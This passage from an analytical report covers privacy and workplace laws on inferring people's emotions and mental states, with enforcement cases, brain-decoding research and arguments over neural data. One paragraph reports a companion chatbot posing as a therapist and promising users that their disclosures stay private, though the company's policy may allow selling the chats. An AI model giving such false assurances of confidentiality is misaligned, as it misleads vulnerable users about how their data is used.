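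Public employers objected most strongly to the definition of surveillance tools, which includes security cameras and key cards. That objection was much more persuasive when the bill restricted many uses of those tools. The law forbids only two, so an employer can keep its cameras and messaging software as long as it does not use AI in them to infer emotions or collect neural data.

### Where each ban applies

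Ordinary consumer chatbots mostly fall outside both laws, because AB 1883 regulates only employers and the European ban covers only workplaces and education. A chatbot can fall under a ban if, for example, a school requires pupils to talk to a voice tutor that infers their frustration, or an employer has an assistant report on its staff's moods.

| Setting | Input | EU AI Act | California AB 1883 | Exceptions |
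|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Employees' faces or voices | Banned | Banned | EU: medical reasons, and safety of life or health. California: safety, to a disputed extent, and some federal aviation and defence work |
| Work | Employees' written messages | Not banned, on the Commission's reading | Banned | California: as above |
| Work | Employees' typing rhythm | Banned | Banned | As for faces and voices |
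| Work | Employees' EEG | Banned if the system infers emotions | Collection by AI surveillance tools banned, even without an inference | As for faces and voices |
| Shops and call centres | Customers' faces or voices | Allowed, with notice and high-risk duties | Probably not covered | None needed |
| Education | Students' faces or voices | Banned | Not covered | EU: medical reasons, and safety of life or health |
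| Education | Students' written work | Not banned, on the Commission's reading | Not covered | None needed |
| Consumer chatbot | Typed messages | Outside the emotion recognition rules | Not covered | None needed |
| Consumer chatbot | Face or voice | Allowed, with notice and high-risk duties | Not covered | None needed |

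## Who could act if a chatbot inferred that its user was depressed?

A regulator could act in California, Colorado, Connecticut or the European Union, but only the EU gives the user a general right to sue. The maximum penalties are large, but regulators have punished very few companies for inferring what people feel. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly enforced a US neural data provision.

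### One diagnosis from four sources

Suppose four companies each conclude that the woman who writes to her chatbot every evening has depression. The headband company infers it from her EEG recordings. A second company, which sells her a wristband that reads muscle signals, infers it from her slowed movement, which can be a symptom of depression. Her employer infers it from her face, using her work webcam, and the chatbot company infers it from her messages. All four are large enough for the laws to apply to them. They all store the label under her name, and none of them asked her permission.

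| Source | California | Colorado | Connecticut | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG headband | Yes, as neural data and health information | Yes, consent needed for the inference | Yes, consent needed for neural and health data | Yes, explicit consent usually needed for health data |
| Muscle-reading wristband | Yes, as health information; whether it is also neural data is unsettled | Yes, consent needed for the inference | Yes, consent needed for health data only | Yes, as for the headband |
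| Chats with an assistant | Yes, as health information | Yes, consent needed for the inference | Yes, consent needed for health data | Yes, as for the headband |
| Work webcam | Yes, under the privacy act now and probably under AB 1883 from January 2027 | Not under the state privacy act | Only a duty to give notice of monitoring | Yes, under the AI Act's ban and the GDPR |

The source of the data matters less than the neural data laws might suggest, because depression is a health condition. In Colorado, the company needs consent for the inference itself, so the dispute over whether brain recordings must identify someone hardly matters here. The result is the same in Connecticut, where the privacy act treats personal data as sensitive when a company uses it to identify someone's mental health condition. Ordinary messages therefore become sensitive when used that way. If the four companies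 had stored just "low mood", only the headband data would have special protection in Connecticut.

| Law | Who may act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | California Privacy Protection Agency or attorney general | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if it is intentional or involves a child the company knows is under 16 |
| California AB 1883 | Labor Commissioner or public prosecutors, and possibly employees on the state's behalf | $500 per violation |
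| Colorado Privacy Act | Attorney general or district attorneys | $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is 60 or older |
| Connecticut Data Privacy Act | Attorney general | $5,000 per wilful violation |
| Connecticut's law on electronic monitoring at work | Labor Commissioner | $500 for a first offence, rising to $3,000 for the third and later ones |
| GDPR | National data protection authorities; the woman can also sue for compensation | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
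| EU AI Act, ban on inferring emotions at work | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

In California, a company seldom needs consent to infer that a user is depressed, so the state would usually penalise it for hiding that inference when she asks for her data, or for ignoring her request to limit how the inference is used.

Colorado counts each affected consumer as a separate violation, so a company that scored 1,000 Coloradans for depression without consent could in theory owe $20 million in penalties. A court could award far less, and no court has yet had to set a penalty for this kind of violation.

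The webcam case is the weakest in the United States, because the privacy acts of Colorado and Connecticut exclude people acting as employees. The Americans with Disabilities Act might help, since it lets an employer require a medical examination of current staff only if it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The woman could argue that software that diagnoses depression from her face is carrying out a medical examination, though this argument is largely untested. She would have to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, before she could sue.

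### Chile's order against Emotiv

The best-known court order over consumer brain data came from Chile. A 2021 amendment to its constitution requires the law to specially protect "brain activity" and "the information derived from it". Guido Girardi, one of the senators who proposed the amendment, later brought the first important case.

Girardi bought an Insight, an EEG headset made by the US company Emotiv, opened an account on the company's cloud service and recorded his brain activity. He could not export his recordings because he had the free licence, not the paid one, according to *Rol N° 105.065-2023 GIRARDI/EMOTIV INC* (2025), a case summary by Mexico's Supreme Court (SCJN). In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for him unanimously, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service. The court held that Emotiv had violated his privacy and mental integrity by storing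 and commercialising his brain data. It ordered the company to delete everything it held from his use of the device, and told the public health and customs authorities to ensure the headset complied with Chilean law.

That order gave Girardi a remedy but did little for other users. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that the health authority concluded in 2024 that the Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv marketed it for research and personal use, and so fell outside its ordinary jurisdiction. Nobody had settled which regulator should supervise the scores that such headsets produce.

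The Insight also gives users performance metrics and responds to "mental commands". The court clearly dealt with stored recordings, but less clearly with scores that software calculates from them. The constitutional phrase "information derived from" brain activity probably covers a depression score based on EEG. Applying it to a score based on chat messages would strain the wording.

Some commentators think that ordinary privacy law could have supported much of the ruling without the amendment. If they are right, Chile's example is more useful to chatbot users than it looks, because ordinary privacy law applies even without a brain sensor. A bill to implement the amendment has passed the Senate, and in April 2026 a committee of the lower house was still hearing from experts, including Rafael Yuste. Chile also passed a data protection law in 2024 that creates a dedicated agency and was due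 to take effect in December 2026.

### Fines in Hungary and Italy

The clearest example of a penalty for inferring emotions is the one Hungary's data protection authority imposed on Budapest Bank for analysing its customers' calls. The software processed new recordings every night, ranked callers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, and kept its results with the recordings for 45 days.

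In 2022 the authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions unless it could comply with the GDPR. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. The law firm CMS lists the fine as Hungary's highest under the GDPR. CMS reports that the bank also used the analysis to rate its call staff, so the software may have scored both customers and employees.

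According to the summary published by the EU's data protection board, EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the bank's own impact assessment found that the analysis posed a high risk to customers' fundamental rights, and the bank went ahead knowing that callers had no technical means of objecting. This is a bad sign for laws that rely on companies to assess themselves, because the assessment was useful mainly as evidence against the bank after the regulator had learned of the analysis by other means.

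Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the chatbot app Replika in February 2023 and fined its US maker, Luka, €5 million in April 2025, though not for inferring users' moods. Replika lets people create a "virtual friend" to serve as a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, describes Replika's purpose as improving users' moods and emotional wellbeing. The Garante found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages. The Garante later tested its age checks and found them still deficient. An appeal was pending when the Garante announced the fine in May 2025.

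These grounds apply to any company that handles conversations carelessly, whether or not it draws conclusions from them. They still help with inferences, because a company with no legal basis for processing messages is unlikely to have one for deriving a depression score from them. The Garante opened a second inquiry into how Luka trained Replika's model, asking what kinds of data the company had used and whether it had anonymised them.

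### What American regulators have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has questioned chatbot companies but has not yet brought a public case over inferred mental states. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to provide information about their companion chatbots, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Among other things, the FTC asked how the companies "use or share personal information obtained through users' conversations". A full answer would probably show whether a company scores its users' moods.

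FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in June 2026 that the report from the agency's study of the chatbot industry was on its way and would inform the agency's enforcement (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). The report had apparently not appeared by early December. In October the agency confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Telecompaper, *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*). The agency had also asked for privacy policies, according to CBS News (October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

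The FTC's main tool is its power to stop unfair or deceptive practices, which works best when a company has broken a promise. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of promising to keep customers' health information private and then sharing it with Facebook and others for advertising. It would be harder for the FTC to act against a chatbot company that inferred depression without telling users and had promised nothing. The FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it caused substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh. The agency also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation.

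Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its users' conversations up for sale. The initial bidder, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, and that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The attorneys general of 42 states and territories objected to the sale. By their count, the data includes the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, which puts the bid at less than 50 cents per account.

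Many of these users had reason to expect confidentiality. In a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). But the Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and thought it might allow the sale of at least some chats (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). By 2 December the court had ordered an independent ombudsman to review any sale of user data (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*). The ombudsman can only advise the judge, who makes the decision.

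The dispute is about messages rather than inferences, but a buyer could run years of old conversations through a language model to estimate whether people were depressed, including people who had long since stopped using the service. Some conversations would need little analysis because the users had asked for mental health advice. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used an AI chatbot for such advice in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight*.

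There is no sign of a public fine, settlement or lawsuit by a regulator under the state neural data laws, though Colorado's provision has been in force since August 2024 and California's since January 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's 2026 survey of neurotechnology law mentions none. Regulators may have sent companies private warnings under either provision.

California's attorney general has used general privacy law in at least one similar case. In July 2025 the health information website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle the attorney general's claims, including one that it had shared with advertisers article titles that suggested a reader had a particular illness.

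### What thirty companies promised

A regulator looking for a first neural data case would have candidates to choose from. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), published by the Neurorights Foundation, surveyed 30 companies that sold neurotechnology to consumers online and compared their privacy policies and user agreements with international standards. Eleven of the companies replied to written questions sent for the survey.

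They concluded that 29 of the 30 companies appeared to have access to users' neural data without any meaningful limit. Only 13 explicitly mentioned neural data in their policies, and eight had no privacy policy for the device that customers could read before buying it. Sixteen told users that they could withdraw consent in at least some circumstances, 14 offered to delete data, and 12 offered both. Only six mentioned encryption. Twelve warned that users' data might pass to a new owner if the company merged or sold its assets, as the data of Character.AI's users may now do.

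Some of the headline figures include companies whose policies were unclear or did not mention the practice. Genser and colleagues report that 29 companies could share data with third parties, but only 20 had policies that allowed it, and the other nine were unclear. They also suggest that more than 85% might sell data, though only two companies implied that they did and 24 did not mention selling. The survey covered only documents, and Genser and colleagues made no claim about what companies intended or did. The Foundation also campaigns for neural data laws. Even so, the finding that most companies did not mention neural data is hard to dismiss, since anyone can check a published policy.

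A Californian has the right to ask a company covered by the state's privacy act to delete her recordings, whatever the company's policy promises. But lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine note that it is unclear how many of these companies are subject to state privacy laws. Small firms may fall below the laws' thresholds.

### Why so few cases arise

People rarely learn that a company has inferred something about their minds. The headband company shows the woman her label because that is what she paid for, but the chatbot company has no reason to. If it uses the label to choose an advertisement for sleeping pills, she sees an ordinary advertisement. Customer service phoned Budapest Bank's angry callers, who would have learned nothing from the call about how the bank had picked them. Even the regulator discovered the software by accident, while dealing with another matter.

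Workers are sometimes better placed to act than consumers, because employers use scores to manage them. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, has a hoarse voice, which has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). She could complain because she knew about the scores. A consumer would have to send an access request based only on a suspicion, and could not check whether the company's answer was complete.

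Secrecy also makes fines a weaker deterrent. If, hypothetically, regulators discovered one such system in fifty, a €650,000 fine would cost a company an average of €13,000 per system, which is less than many software projects cost. A much larger maximum penalty helps only if the chance of discovery is not close to zero.

Some inferences leave no record for a regulator to examine. The Hungarian authority could examine results that the bank's software had kept for 45 days. A chatbot company could estimate a user's mood just before choosing an advertisement, and store only the messages and the advertisement. A language model may also hold an estimate only in its activations while it writes a reply. To reconstruct either estimate, a regulator would need the same messages and the same version of the model, which the company may since have replaced.

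Most people consent to an app's terms, its privacy policy and all its uses of their data by pressing one button. Colorado, Connecticut and the EU do not accept this as valid consent for sensitive data, but the company can carry on until someone challenges it. The terms may also say little about who receives a label next. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers found no major neurotechnology provider that explicitly prohibited using its devices' outputs in decisions about jobs, insurance or medical care. They point out that the usual disclaimer that a score is not a medical diagnosis does not stop an employer from asking for the score or a court from demanding it in a custody dispute.

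A woman who overcame these obstacles would usually still need a public official to enforce the law. California's privacy act lets people sue only over certain data breaches, and the Colorado and Connecticut acts do not let them sue at all. Attorneys general have many other laws to enforce and are unlikely to prioritize one person's mood label. Washington's health data act lets individuals sue, but only if they show injury to their business or property, which a secret guess about depression seldom causes.

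California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Users harmed by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. But this requirement covers how a chatbot responds to distress, so a company that followed the procedure and also sold its users' depression scores would not break that part of the law.

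Europeans have the broadest right to sue, and one of the leading cases on it concerned an inferred political preference. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate which parties people were likely to favour. It linked one man to a party without his consent, and he found this insulting and claimed €1,000 for his distress. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant must prove damage, though it need not be serious. The woman could therefore sue over her depression label if she could show that it had distressed her, but few people would pay a lawyer to recover a sum like €1,000.

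Vermont's H.814 is the extreme case because it has no enforcement mechanism. A Vermonter who discovered that a chatbot company had labelled her as depressed would have no right under the act to complain to a regulator or sue.

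## Is brain data different in kind from behaviour?

Brain data differs from behaviour mostly in degree. People have less control over a brain recording than over what they write, but consumer brain sensors usually reveal less about a person than a long conversation does. Most US neural data laws are based on the assumption that measurements of the nervous system are special.

### Four claims about neural data

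The argument for special protection combines four claims:

1. Neural data gives more direct access to the mind than behaviour does. Ienca and Andorno wrote that it relates "very directly to one's inner life and personhood".
2. The brain produces it involuntarily. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste stress that brain signals include subconscious activity, which can expose things that people do not recognise in themselves.
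3. People cannot withhold it. Wajnerman-Paz, in *Is Mental Privacy a Component of Personal Identity?*, treats privacy as a psychological ability to control what others learn, and not only as a right. A device that reads the brain could bypass that ability.
4. It reveals thoughts that people have never expressed. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste reason that if thought is inviolable, the data from which someone could infer it should be too.

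The Colorado legislature made a similar case for its 2024 act, citing what neural data can reveal about mental states and emotions. But a claim like this shows that brain data is exceptional only if it is true of brain data and not of behaviour.

### How direct is the access?

Some arguments for the directness of brain data do not compare it with behaviour. López-Silva, Wajnerman-Paz and Molnar-Gabor (2024), in *Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy*, point out that brain activity is causally closer to behaviour than genes are, and so predicts it better. This is a good reason to protect brain data at least as strictly as genetic data, but it does not distinguish brain data from text, which is itself behaviour. They also note that neural data tracks mental states from moment to moment, but a video call does this too, because it records a face many times a second.

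López-Silva and colleagues also argue that some neural data is information in the brain, not merely about it, because certain brain activity has the function of representing things. Protecting the information would then partly mean protecting the brain itself. They still reject the Morningside Group's comparison of neural data with organs, which people may donate but not sell. One reason to agree with them is that someone who sells a kidney no longer has it, whereas the headband company can sell or delete the woman's recording without changing her brain.

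The leading sceptics doubt that brain data gives direct access to mental states. Susser and Cabrera (2023), in *Brain Data in Context*, observe that engineers must choose how to filter, process and display a brain signal, and that each choice adds uncertainty. A recording also reveals little about a person's mental life until someone links it to behaviour or other measurements. The headband's developers make that link by asking test wearers how they feel, so the label "low mood" depends on people's own reports whether it comes from a headband or a chatbot.

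The claim that brain data differ in kind because they are more direct is stronger if it is about control. A person can stop, rephrase or lie between having a thought and sending a message, but she can do much less between having a thought and the voltage appearing on her scalp. On this version, directness matters only because it reduces her control, so the claim depends on how much control people have over each kind of data.

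### What decoders recover in the laboratory

The best-known evidence that brain data can reveal unexpressed thought comes from Alexander Huth's team at the University of Texas at Austin. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), the team scanned three people with fMRI as they listened to 16 hours of stories, then built a decoder for each person that matched brain activity to the meanings of words and phrases. On new stories, the decoders usually recovered the gist but not the exact words. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet".

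The decoders also worked when participants heard nothing and silently imagined telling one of five short stories. The researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output. This supports the claim about unexpressed thought, but only under narrow conditions. A decoder built for one person failed on another, and participants could defeat their own decoder by naming animals in their heads or silently telling a different story.

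Decoding now requires less cooperation from the person being scanned. Airhart (2025), in *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia*, reports that the team cut the training time to about an hour, and that the method works even for people who have difficulty understanding language. The researchers adapt a model built for someone else, using brain activity recorded while the new person watches short films, according to The Daily Texan's *UT researchers develop AI brain decoder with promising uses for aphasia patients* (2025). Nobody can do this secretly, since the person must still lie in a scanner, but lawmakers should not assume that decoding will always require many hours of training.

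Other teams use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. It follows rapid changes much better than fMRI, though it also relies on laboratory equipment. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, recorded 35 volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised. The average character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added characters as a share of the true text, was 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG. Individual error rates with MEG ranged from 18% to 47%. A second version of the system correctly decoded up to 78% of words, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery* (2026). However, the volunteers in the first study were typing the sentences as the system decoded them, so it did not recover anything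 they were keeping back.

Decoding what people hear is harder. The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) cites a system with a character error rate of 65.8% after ten hours of MEG per participant. *Technical Report on RUNE* (Yang and Duan, 2026) describes a newer system that ranks candidate words and puts the right one in its top ten about 64% of the time.

Some of the reported progress did not come from brain signals. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used data from 723 people who read or listened to five million words. The software took a three-second segment of recording from the start of each word and processed all the segments of a sentence together. Because neighbouring segments overlapped, it could work out how long each word lasted, and so guess that a very short one was "the".

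Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, tested the effect of timing shortcuts by replacing one listener's brain recordings with synthetic signals that had the same overlaps. Accuracy on the fifty most common words was 22.0% with the synthetic signals and 22.3% with the real recordings. It fell to 9.5% when the software processed each real segment separately. A company that claims to decode thoughts should therefore have to show how its software performs without any brain data.

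Removing the shortcut eventually led to better decoding. Jayalath and Parker Jones scored each possible sentence by combining evidence from the brain with a language model's judgement of how plausible the sentence was:

score = Σ (brain evidence for each word) + λ × log P(sentence)

Here P is the probability that the language model gives the sentence, and λ sets how much that probability counts. The word error rate was 65.6% with one brain response per word and 36.6% with five. The task was still much easier than listening in on someone's thoughts, because the software knew when each word began and chose from 92 words.

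Silent speech is still the hardest kind of speech for devices outside the skull to decode. *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech* explains that no outward behaviour marks when an imagined word begins, and treats continuous decoding as an open challenge.

Szoskiewicz and Yuste cite a 2024 brain implant system that decoded the attempted speech of people with a paralysing disease with up to 97.5% accuracy. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* describes Nancy Smith, a paralysed woman whose implant detected her intention to play a piano key hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to. The same laboratory also decoded internal dialogue from two people, though with an extremely small vocabulary. These are the clearest cases of reading thoughts that someone has not expressed or even noticed. But implants require surgery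 and come under medical regulation, so they are a weak justification for laws about consumer headbands.

### A headband and a diary

Scientific American reports that consumer EEG shows broad states such as focus, tiredness and anxiety. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste note that its accuracy varies considerably from person to person. They also cite a study in which a model trained on 175 hours of EEG correctly identified almost half of 512 spoken phrases, which shows that more data can partly make up for a weak signal. EEG still performs far worse than the best laboratory equipment. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) cites a test in which software placed the right audio clip among its ten best guesses up to 70.7% of the time with MEG, but only 25.7% with EEG.

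A woman's brain-sensing headband might show that she is tense at nine in the evening. Her messages to a chatbot might show that she is tense because her sister has stopped calling, that she blames herself, and that she has begun to avoid her friends. Even if both companies label her as tense, the chatbot company also knows why. For someone who confides in a chatbot, the messages are probably more revealing than the headband data.

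This comparison could change as sensors improve. López-Silva and colleagues warn against waiting until mind-reading devices are fully developed, because by then it will be hard to get companies and customers to change, as happened with social networks. This is a reasonable argument for acting early on headbands, and it applies at least as strongly to language models, which are also improving and already have far more users.

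### Who can hold something back?

Tone of voice, typing rhythm and facial movement are partly involuntary too. A nervous speaker's voice may shake however carefully she chooses her words, and typing patterns can show signs of Parkinson's disease. People also have some control over their brain activity. The participants in Texas resisted the decoder by thinking about something else, and neurofeedback devices help people change their brain activity by showing it to them as it happens.

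People have the least control over quick reactions. Marcello Ienca told Scientific American that EEG can detect small voltage changes within hundreds of milliseconds of a person perceiving something, and that these could show how the person's attention and decisions relate to it. The video game experiment that extracted players' PINs relied on such reactions, and a player cannot easily avoid recognising a familiar number. Pupils also react involuntarily, although they give a cruder signal.

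The more useful distinction is between what people compose and what a sensor picks up while they are doing something else. The chatbot receives only what the woman types, but a headband records her whether or not she wants to communicate. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste give the example of someone who consents to a morning session with a meditation headset but is still wearing it later in the day, while it measures their anxiety. A webcam that stays on after a meeting raises the same problem. By this distinction, EEG belongs with the face and the voice rather than with typed words.

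Even when people type, they control only their words, not what others can infer from them. The woman can avoid the word "sad", but she is unlikely to know that mentioning four in the morning raises a model's estimate that she is depressed. López-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that software can draw conclusions from people's posts and likes that those people could not have anticipated.

Neural data may also be given too much authority. *Minding Rights* notes that neurotechnology could be used to verify or contest people's accounts of their own mental states. If the woman says she feels fine but the headband's reading suggests otherwise, an insurer may trust the headband because it measures her brain, even though the chatbot's estimate might be more accurate. This risk is a good reason for strict evidence rules for brain-based labels, whatever one thinks of the other claims.

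### Unexpressed thought

Defenders of special protection can reply that people have at least partial control over their behaviour. The woman decided to send her messages, whereas nobody decides to emit a brain signal, and human rights law distinguishes between what people think and what they express. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought and lets states limit only the outward manifestation of religion or belief. Article 10 protects expression but lets states restrict it for purposes such as preventing crime. Privacy can also yield to other interests, but Ienca and Andorno list freedom of thought among the very few absolute rights, alongside freedom from slavery and torture.

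If thought has absolute protection and expression does not, using a device to reach unexpressed thought is more serious than using software to analyse a message. This is the best argument for treating neural data as exceptional, because it gives a reason for the source of the data to matter even when a diary reveals more than a brain recording.

However, the argument does not fit neural data closely. Most consumer EEG detects tiredness or arousal, which probably do not count as thoughts. Taken literally, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste's principle would also protect diaries, search histories and chats, because people can infer thoughts from them too. The narrow laws that the Neurorights Foundation recommends do not protect these.

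Legal scholarship on brain-reading distinguishes collecting neural data from interpreting it. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* treats collection as a question of privacy under Article 8. Freedom of thought and expression become relevant when someone interprets the data to infer mental processes, such as hidden intentions. A chatbot company that infers its users' intentions also interprets data in this way.

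Inferences are harder to classify when they go beyond what the writer meant to disclose. Suppose the woman writes "I cancelled dinner again", hoping to be asked what is wrong. She has then expressed her low mood, though indirectly. Now suppose software compares forty evenings of messages and concludes that she no longer trusts the party she has always voted for, which she has told nobody. Her messages are expression, but the better view is that the doubt inferred from them is unexpressed thought. One could call the doubt expressed because she wrote all the evidence for it, but she never communicated it and may not have admitted it to herself. Its content is as private as if a scanner had found it.

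That does not mean the doubt should have absolute protection. An absolute right allows no exceptions, so a chatbot that noticed unstated suicidal thoughts and offered a helpline would violate it, and a jury could not infer a defendant's intentions from his letters. Even protection against brain-reading is not absolute at present. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* concludes that European human rights law does not universally prohibit non-consensual brain-reading in criminal justice. Ienca and Andorno themselves wanted mental privacy to be a right with limits.

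A more workable reading limits the absolute part of freedom of thought to protection against force and punishment. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that nobody may be compelled to reveal their thoughts. A government would violate the core of the right if it forced a dissident into a brain scanner, or if it imprisoned him for disloyalty that a scan had found or that software had inferred from his emails. Under this reading, inference without force or punishment raises a question of privacy, and the Convention's privacy article expressly protects correspondence as well as private life.

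### Are existing privacy concepts enough?

Susser and Cabrera think that ordinary privacy law and theory can deal with neural data without a new right. They point out that people guess at each other's mental states all the time without doing wrong, and that genetic tests and online tracking raise similar concerns about intimate information. López-Silva and colleagues answer that people can usually hide their feelings from each other by changing how they behave, and that technology is weakening this defence. Their answer is persuasive, but it supports protection from any technology that does this, including software that analyses text.

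Other sceptics, whom López-Silva and colleagues also discuss, argue that nobody can violate mental privacy, because only the person having an experience knows what it is like. But people want to hide what they think, and others can learn that without sharing the experience. A man who suspects his doctor of a mistake may not care whether anyone shares the feeling of suspicion, but he does care whether the doctor finds out that he has it.

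Susser and Cabrera recommend the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity in place of a new right. The theory holds that information should move in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient expects her neurologist to study her EEG but not to pass it to an advertiser. They apply the theory to healthcare, criminal justice and marketing, and find existing approaches adequate in all three. They worry that emphasising what is unique about the brain could weaken wider efforts to strengthen privacy law.

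The same contextual integrity test applies to both the headband and the chatbot, which is a considerable advantage. The test works less well where norms have not settled. Some users treat a chatbot as a confidant and others as a search engine, so it is unclear what either group should expect a company to do with an inference about their moods.

Liv and Greenbaum (2024), in *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws*, agree that the existing right to privacy covers the mind, but they want specific legislation for neural data, like the rules for genetic data. They note that in the Emotiv case, Chile's Supreme Court relied on a broad mix of rights and regulations, most of them not specific to the brain. The comparison with genetics suggests a practical argument for special rules even if neural data is not different in kind. A regulator can easily recognise an EEG file or a DNA sequence,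 but may not know that a company has inferred anything from a chat. This argument is weaker for muscle-reading wristbands, whose legal status varies by state.

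## What are the objections to regulating inferences about the mind?

Critics raise five main objections to laws that limit inferences about mental states. Two of them justify rejecting the broadest laws, but none justifies rejecting every such law. A ban on inferring mental states would forbid ordinary conversation with a machine, and a rule protecting all data that might reveal a mental state would protect nearly all data. In the United States, courts could also strike down some narrower rules on free speech grounds, particularly those aimed at advertising. Critics are right that some inferences protect people and that others are wrong, but these points affect how legislators should write a rule, not whether they should have one.

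### Understanding people means inferring what they want

When a man asks a colleague whether she has a phone charger, he usually wants to borrow it. If she just says "yes", she has missed what he meant. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1957 that a speaker means something by intending the listener to recognise that intention. If he was right, understanding a remark always involves inferring something about the speaker's mind.

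Chatbots have to infer mental states to be useful. When a user types "it's still not working", a useful reply depends on what she is trying to do, what she believes the problem is and whether she is losing patience. A law that banned software from making such inferences would ban useful chatbots, along with search engines that guess what people are looking for. Requiring consent would be little better, because users would have to agree before the first reply and would soon agree to everything without reading it.

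The EU's AI Act could ban some ordinary office software. The European Commission thinks the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work also covers intentions, and an employee could argue that it covers written text. If both interpretations were right, an office assistant that read "can you make this shorter?" and worked out what the employee wanted would be illegal.

Technology Liberation Front's *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy* (2011) made a wider version of the argument. The post argues that no clear line separates the inferences a law would ban from those of a butcher who recommends a steak after years of seeing what a customer buys, or a phone company that calls to offer a customer a better plan based on past use. Public employers raised a similar worry about the word "infer" in the bill that became AB 1883, California's workplace surveillance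 law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The best reply is that a law can regulate what a company does with an inference without restricting the inference itself. A chatbot could infer that a user is frustrated in order to answer her better, but the law could apply if the company kept that conclusion for its own purposes, sold it or used it to choose advertisements. California's privacy act already draws a roughly similar line, since it counts an inference as personal information only if the business uses it to build a profile. A butcher would be permitted to use what he knows about a customer because he uses it to serve her and she can see him doing it.

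The line has to depend on the purpose of an inference, because whether the inference is stored is a poor guide. A companion chatbot that remembers a user was sad yesterday, and asks how she is today, has stored a mood for her benefit. Another might notice the same sadness, store nothing, and immediately offer her a paid subscription. The second deserves more scrutiny. Some cases will still be hard to classify, because a company can call almost anything part of its service.

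The overbreadth objection also applies to regulating what software is able to infer. Tech Policy Press' *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* argues that privacy law should govern the "inferential capabilities" that companies build on data. That could work for impact assessments, but it would fail as the trigger for a ban, because any model that can follow a conversation can also infer moods. AB 1883 would have had this trigger if legislators had not removed the words "capable of".

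### If any data can be sensitive, which data should the law protect?

In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that AI inferences put privacy laws "in a bind" whether or not the laws recognise them. If a law protects only data that is sensitive on its face, such as a diagnosis, the protection achieves little because a company can infer the diagnosis from a person's shopping and messages. If the law also protects any data from which someone could infer a diagnosis, almost everything becomes sensitive, including data about groceries, exercise and bedtimes. Solove concludes that most organisations already handle vast amounts of data illegally under laws that protect such data.

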